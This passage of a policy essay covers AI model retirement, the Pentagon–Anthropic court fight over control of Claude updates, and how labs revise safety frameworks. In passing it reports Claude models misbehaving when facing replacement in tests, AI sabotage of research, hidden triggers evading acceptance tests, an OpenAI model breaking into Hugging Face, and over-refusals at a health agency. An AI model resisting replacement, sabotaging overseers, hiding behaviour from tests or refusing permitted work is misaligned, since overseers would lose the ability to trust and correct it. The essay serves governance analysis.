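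There is something to this argument, but it could be used to dismiss any complaint from anyone who liked the product. It also fits poorly with what OpenAI did. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI gave low usage and better replacements as the reasons and did not mention any danger from GPT-4o. Business customers kept the model for longer, and developers could still build on its dated versions. An urgent hazard would have justified a short deadline for everyone. Concern about gradual harm to dependent users would favor a longer one, since, according to Willison's post, the professor Casey Fiesler warned that people who rely on a model for life advice may be hurt by losing it without notice.

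### Longer notice, continued access and stored weights

The simplest remedy is to give consumers the kind of notice that API customers get. Six months' notice would mean running an old model for longer, but OpenAI was already keeping dated versions of GPT-4o in service for developers, so the extra cost might have been modest. The rule would still need an exception for safety, because without one the April update would have stayed in place throughout the notice period.

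Longer notice does little for someone who has no adequate replacement. Lai proposes "end-of-life" pathways, including archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Wu asks developers to disclose major changes while a model is still in service and to check whether its replacement supports established uses. OpenAI did some of this when it used complaints about GPT-4o to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than six weeks after citing it as part of its response to those complaints.

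Anthropic has gone furthest on preservation. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, partly because some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement in fictional test scenarios, and partly in case models have interests that matter morally.

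Users can access a retired model only if someone runs its stored weights. Anthropic kept running Claude Opus 3 after formally retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes continued access for all paying users of its chat service, and on request through the API. The company chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and made no such promise for other models. At OpenAI, GPT-4o's popularity delayed its withdrawal by six months.

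Preserving a model's weights is risky if the model is dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a deployed model that turns out to have dangerous abilities in building biological weapons or improving itself. If its weights were kept after an emergency shutdown, a thief could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out, and Häggström concludes that Anthropic should then break its commitment to preserve weights. The objection is sound in that case but weak for a model like GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already offered to the public for 21 months. A preservation promise could allow for both cases by naming in advance the dangers that would justify deletion and the people who would have to agree to it.

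## Claude at the Pentagon: who controls updates to a military system

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, national security users have had their own models, called Claude Gov, which they access through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. These customers decide when to install a new version, which ChatGPT users could not do with GPT-4o. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, nevertheless declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because officials feared that the company would alter Claude or switch it off. Anthropic challenged the declaration in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

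### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department had not treated these two limits as a security risk before the dispute. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

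In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

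Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that the company would be labeled a supply chain risk. The Department formally applied the label on 3 March and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

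### The fear in Michael's memorandum

The Department's technical case rests on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or back doors in a system the Department could not inspect. He cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

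Some of the suspicion came from a single conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to prevent it.

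The fear was reasonable for anyone who knew AI mainly from consumer products such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI had replaced the model without asking users. An army could hardly rely on a system that its supplier could change this way during a battle.

### What Anthropic could reach

In her order of 27 August, the California judge, Rita Lin, described how a version of Claude Gov gets into military use. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Department or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Department then run security tests and their own evaluations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests. The version goes into service if the Department approves it.

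From then on the model is static, meaning its weights stay the same until someone replaces them. It does not learn from use, so new data cannot make it drift. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Nor can Anthropic send out a small patch, as the maker of an ordinary program would. It has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests.

| Power over Claude on military systems | Anthropic | The Department and its contractors |
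|---|---|---|
| Train a new version | Yes | No, but the Department can ask for changes |
| Approve a version for use | No | Yes, after testing it |
| Alter or shut down the version in service | No | Can stop using it or replace it |
| See what users ask it | No | Yes |
| Restrict its use by contract | Yes, if the customer agrees | Can accept the terms or go elsewhere |

Most of this evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. But the Department ran the systems he described and could have contradicted him, and it did not. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in updates, and the Department's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

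Customer custody also has drawbacks. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a version the Department was using, it could send a warning and offer a replacement, but the faulty model would stay in service until the Department acted. Custody also shifts the risk of tampering from Anthropic to whoever runs the servers. Lin had no reason to consider whether an employee of a contractor or cloud company could alter the weights, because the Department's complaint was about Anthropic.

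### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". The two prohibited uses were contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Department did with Claude. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour.

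The Department still had a practical objection. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. No software would have stopped an officer who skipped the call, but one who followed the contract would have had to wait for an answer, possibly during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, described the problem as operational uncertainty, which arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to refuse such a contract, but a weaker reason to suspect the supplier of sabotage.

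Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the weights apply whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The appeals court in Washington gave such episodes more weight, noting that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

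A developer can cause an episode like the one at the disease agency without having access to the running system or intending to obstruct anyone. During training, the developer makes thousands of decisions about what its model should decline, and the customer receives all of them together. Lawfare described the government's concern in the California case as undisclosed guardrails, which are a much more credible worry than a remote off switch.

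### Two statutes and two results

The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the two designations went to different courts. The California case concerned section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed after malware on a USB drive compromised classified networks, according to Lawfare. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts and hacking, under which a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms.

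Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. The Department had produced no concrete reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had not explained why milder measures would fail, although the statute required it to consider them. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal determination to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin found this hard to reconcile with calling the company an unacceptable threat.

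Lin also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin made clear that the Department remained free to stop buying Claude, but Hegseth had also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. His lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this.

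The other case went directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a law the Yale Journal on Regulation called rarely used. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, for instance to "deny" its function. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Department.

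The result depended heavily on how the majority defined two verbs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, to "manipulate" meant to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" meant to decline to grant or allow. Neither required a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said that the definition depended on what the company did, not why.

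Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the Department could not use systems that stayed "trapped in amber". The majority concluded that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

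The courts mostly agreed about the technology. Lin had also considered future versions, and pointed out that the Department decided when to deploy them, so it could have heard Anthropic's side before acting. The majority in Washington thought the power to refuse a new version did not help much, because a military that kept refusing would be left with an ageing model.

The wording of the statutes explains only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but it also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. It found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the need for speed justified giving the company its hearing afterwards. The court was also more willing than Lin to defer to the military. In April, it had declined to suspend the designation after weighing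 limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The majority's account of the contract term does not fit well with what the Department said in California, where its lawyers wrote that the danger of a secretly altered model existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. A defender of the Department could answer that Anthropic's refusal to sign was evidence of what it might later do in training. That is possible, but it is an odd inference, because Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to help its customer leave.

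### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. The surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", suggested to her that Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

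Her objection applies beyond this case. Every developer arranges and controls its model's behaviour by training it, so in the majority's sense every developer manipulates its product. Anthropic was a risk because it was willing to decline some uses, and any supplier might do that one day. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

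The majority's best reply is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer for military decisions, while a private company does not. Katsas wrote that weighing the competing risks was a job for the President and the Secretary. He also defended the Department's choice of a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every major contractor. In May, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer had answered that a customer who dislikes a model can choose not to buy it. The Department replied in California that this would not address Claude's presence in contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to have ways of handling it.

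On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full court instead of a panel of three judges. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

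### What a veto over updates protects

A customer that holds its own copy of the model and approves each replacement has much more control than one that pins a version on the supplier's servers. The supplier cannot secretly swap that copy or retire it at short notice. If the customer dislikes the next version, it can keep running the one it has, provided its licence allows that.

The veto is useful only while the old version is good enough, and the events of spring 2026 show how short that time can be. On 7 April, about five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for cyber defence. Lin describes news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. Lin took this as evidence that the government did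 not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. It supports the D.C. Circuit's remark about amber equally well, because the government wanted Anthropic's newest model even while in open conflict with the company.

The Department depends even more on Anthropic because an update replaces the whole model. A customer of ordinary software can sometimes install a security fix and decline a new feature. The Department can't get a new Claude's better coding without also accepting the changes in what it refuses to do. It can ask for a different combination of changes, but Anthropic does the training.

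### What acceptance tests can find

The Department tests a new version by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests are good at finding overt differences. If the old version translated intercepted messages and the new one declines to, a tester who runs the same messages through both will probably notice. Holding a static copy helps because the baseline does not change between tests.

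The Department's tests are also more independent of the training than OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o was. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, so it would struggle to train a model to pass those tests without improving it more generally.

Rare differences are much harder to find. If a new version wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, testers who try 1,000 random requests have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of seeing no wrongful refusals. They would need roughly 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The refusals may also be concentrated in a situation nobody thought to test, and ordinary prompts, however many are tried, might not reveal a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden behind a trigger.

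Lin found that the Department had offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a sabotaged model, and had not claimed that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had turned up any wrongdoing. That was enough to decide the case against the Department, which had the burden of justifying its actions, but Lin did not find that the tests would catch a sabotaged model. The order does not include how many tests the Department runs, how it chooses them or how often they catch deliberately planted faults, all of which an engineer would want to know when deciding whether to trust the next version.

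Tests also reveal only what a model does and cannot make the supplier build a different one. If a new version fails, the Department has to keep the old version or turn to another company.

### Several suppliers, stored weights and agreed terms

The most direct way for the Department to avoid depending on one supplier is to use several. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors. Switching is possible but slow. One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model, while trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts. The Department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. A second supplier is therefore much more useful if the Department has already tested its model and connected it to important systems, which means paying for capacity it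 may seldom use.

A second supplier reduces the first's power to hold up an operation. It offers less protection against hidden changes, since the Department conceded that other companies' models are equally opaque. The Department could also weaken this remedy by using the supply chain label against companies that refuse its terms. The remaining suppliers would learn to agree with the Department, and some careful companies might not bid.

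A neutral third party could also hold a copy of the weights in escrow and release it to the customer under conditions fixed in advance, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or withdrawal from the contract. This would add little for the Department day to day, because its contractors already have working copies. It would matter if Anthropic ended the licence or could no longer support the model.

To build the next version of the model, the Department would need training data, code, a great deal of computing power and people who know how to use them, in addition to the weights held in escrow. With the weights alone, it could still retrain the existing model to some extent, perhaps to remove refusals it disliked. Anthropic would then lose the only limit on military use that operates inside the model, so it would have good reason to let the holder run the weights but not modify them. Escrow would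 also create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, the government might have obtained Claude without the contractual limits. But as with escrow, Anthropic's staff would still have trained each new version. An official who feared that Anthropic would secretly change the model would have had more reason to fear it if the company had been forced to cooperate.

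Agreeing on terms for changes would be cheaper. A contract could require the supplier to give several months' notice of a new version, list every change it knowingly made to what the model refuses, and support the old version until the new one passes the customer's tests. It could also specify who may grant an exception to a usage limit and how quickly they must answer, so that no officer has to call the supplier during an attack.

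Such terms cannot prevent a supplier from lying, but they would make an undisclosed restriction a breach of contract and show testers where to look first. They would also have dealt with most of the disagreement between the two sides, since Anthropic had been open about its two limits from the start. The Department could reasonably have insisted on terms like these and gone to another supplier if Anthropic refused, though that would probably have been a significant loss given how much its own officials wanted Mythos.

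## Safety frameworks and behaviour rules: who may redefine harm

The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would have changed what Anthropic could forbid without changing Claude's weights. AI companies rewrite such rules for their other customers fairly often, and they rarely need anyone's consent. A new definition of harm affects the product in several ways. Trainers score sample answers against the written rules, so changing a rule changes which answers the model learns to give. Engineers build filters from a list of forbidden content, so a shorter list blocks less. Testers look for the dangers listed in company policy and may not look for others. None of this is a security breach if the change has the proper approvals.

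In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

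That explanation is hard to reconcile with so many approvals. Reviewers from several departments can all miss, or all accept, something that an outsider would quickly object to. Meta deleted the rule as unilaterally as it had written it, and nobody would have wanted it to spend months consulting first. But Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document, so the public could not see what replaced the deleted lines.

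### Everyday rules and catastrophic thresholds

Meta's standards, OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 all govern everyday behaviour. The constitution describes at length the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations and why.

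Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and describe what the company should do when a model reaches one.

Users may notice a change to an everyday rule because it shows up in the replies. A change to a threshold for catastrophic harm affects whether the company pauses training, tightens security or labels a model dangerous, but it may not change any replies, and outsiders learn of it almost entirely from documents.

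| Rules | Who drafts or proposes changes | Who approves them | Are old versions public? | Does the company give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Any employee can propose; staff draft | Staff from several departments | Yes | Yes, briefly in a changelog and at more length in some posts |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic staff, with comments from outside experts and Claude models | Not stated | Yes, including the 2023 version | Yes, for most of the rules and for the 2026 rewrite |
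| Meta's chatbot standards | Meta staff | Legal, public policy and engineering staff | No | Only that the deleted passages were errors |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting a trust | Yes, some with marked-up changes | Yes, usually in a paragraph |

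Anthropic has the clearest procedure for changing its framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Marked-up copies of a new version are most useful for small edits. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) offered one for each of four modest revisions but none for version 3.0, a complete rewrite.

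Few AI companies keep good records of changes to their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The study found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a changelog outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a reasonable adaptation or a retreat from a commitment. The scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse.

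### A footnote about insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote. It followed its procedure and published its reasons, but people still disagree about what the change meant.

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It wrote ASL-3 mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One part of the standard covers misuse by customers, and another, the ASL-3 Security Standard, covers theft of the model's weights. Before the change, the only insiders the security standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee recruited by a capable foreign government. Anthropic did not promise to stop them from stealing the weights, but other employees were in scope.

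Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May. It promised robust controls against insiders, but excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The definition depended on access rather than skill, so it covered a junior engineer with such access but not a skilled hacker without it.

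Anthropic posted the new text with a marked-up copy and described it as a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic's changelog gives two reasons. The first is that, for weapons, the company worried most about large numbers of people using a model with no safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through stolen weights, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. The second concerns models that could automate AI research, which the standard also covered. For these models, Anthropic said the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from within, which does not require stealing weights.

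Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the change within days. He said Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from employees with access to "systems that process model weights", and had not explained what those systems included or what share of its staff had access to them. He also pointed out that Anthropic had loosened the standard about a week before it had to meet it.

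A later argument concerned the word "insider" in Anthropic's policy. The policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic would resist, and Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, which would mean Anthropic still had to resist attacks by the cloud companies' staff. One critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its policy, because an espionage team with an executive's backing could get physical access to the machines.

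An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion covered people with authorised access to the weights, wherever they worked. It did not cover a partner's staff who could touch the machines but had no authorisation, and the Anthropic employee had the impression that the company was well protected against them. The critic had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and feared that Anthropic's reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but could not explain why the footnote referred to access to systems instead of weights. The employee promised to press for a clearer version.

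I find Anthropic's argument about weapons only partly convincing. A jailbreak is probably the more likely route to an unguarded model. But a company can patch a jailbreak, whereas it cannot recall weights once a single thief has posted them online, and such a leak would give large numbers of people the unguarded model Anthropic feared. The timing is harder to defend. It could mean that the company had thought more carefully about its threats as the deadline approached, or that it had found it could not meet the old standard, and the published record fits either explanation.

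The exclusion dealt with theft, but anyone with access to the systems that process the weights may also be well placed to alter them. Anthropic has since acknowledged this risk. For models that can automate AI research, its current policy recommends that developers guard against unauthorised modification of models and against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

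### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI had revised its framework a month before Anthropic's footnote. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk and kept only the "high" and "critical" levels. OpenAI also added research categories, such as whether a model can hide its abilities or prevent a shutdown.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It would instead handle them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. After this change, a model could no longer fail the framework's tests for being very good at persuasion, even though persuasion was as harmful as before.

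OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted the condition that overall risk must not increase. OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition was met. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

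OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level, the top of its scale, until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI would write that specification itself, so it controlled both the halt and the condition for ending it.

The question became practical in August 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the power being monitored. Constantin (2026) reports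 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. OpenAI adopted the new practices before the new text. When it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it still linked to its post about the April 2025 version. Changing the practices first made sense in an emergency, but for a time outsiders could not have worked out OpenAI's current rules from its framework.

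It was also unclear who was responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic made a more fundamental change on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its earlier policies had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter measures are now in the second group.

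Anthropic describes this as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The collective action argument has some force, but almost any competitor could use it to justify almost any retreat from its safety commitments. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

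The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and submit some of them to outside reviewers. In April, Anthropic gave the trust that advises on policy changes the power to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers assess the reports but have no vote on amendments to the policy.

Four smaller revisions had followed by July, and two of them changed the threshold for automated AI research. One test for that threshold is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI systems' abilities, not researchers' productivity. If those abilities normally improved ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean they improved about 81-fold in that time.

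In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it means AI could take over a large share of the company's research without meeting this test. A model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost would meet a separate one. In February, before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that it was getting harder to rule out the research threshold then in force.

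In the July revision, Anthropic also stopped promising complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to regulate changes to these frameworks. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework.

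Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own thresholds and protections and makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. Nobody has to approve the change, so a company could loosen a standard, release a model under it the next day and explain the change nearly a month later. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by insiders, but it does not specify how strong that protection must be.

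Developers also choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53, and says that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. The duty to justify changes therefore seems to cover the compliance documents, while the companies can amend their better-known frameworks under their own procedures. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a company that secretly ignored its voluntary policy but would not apply to one that openly weakened it.

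Even a compliance document can change the definition of harm slightly. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's document refers to more than 50 fatalities and does not mention injuries. It introduces the figure with "including", so OpenAI may not have meant to narrow the definition.

OpenAI's procedure for changing this document is also incomplete, because the section headed "Update and approval process" does not name anyone who must approve changes. Various executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose updates, the legal department oversees the process, and two boards or board committees receive material changes "for oversight".

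New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's approach closely. It creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Like California's SB 53, it lets developers decide which risks are acceptable and gives the state no veto over changes to their frameworks.

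The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must record how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused and must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act since August 2026.

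The European code also requires every signatory to consider certain risks, including harmful manipulation. This is presumably why manipulation appears in OpenAI's 2026 document, a year after the company dropped it from the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI has not yet said how much manipulation would be unacceptable, and it set no capability tiers for it, although it did for cyberattacks and weapons. It calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before release.

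If Anthropic amended its insider footnote today, SB 53 would probably make little difference. The company published the change and its reasons on time in 2025 without being legally required to, and it might still call the revision minor. The European code would be a stronger check because it expects signatories' security to address threats from insiders, and the AI Office could ask why the people with the most access were exempt. None of the three laws requires a company to give reasons for changing everyday behaviour rules such as Meta's.

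### Asking the public

Several companies have asked ordinary people to help write behaviour rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and to add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements that groups with different opinions supported, turned them into a constitution and trained a small model on it. They compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

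The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, but put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias across nine categories than the model trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well in tests of mathematics, language, helpfulness and harmlessness, despite serious worry that public input would make the model worse. The trial was less useful for divisive questions because its method filtered out statements on which the groups disagreed. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

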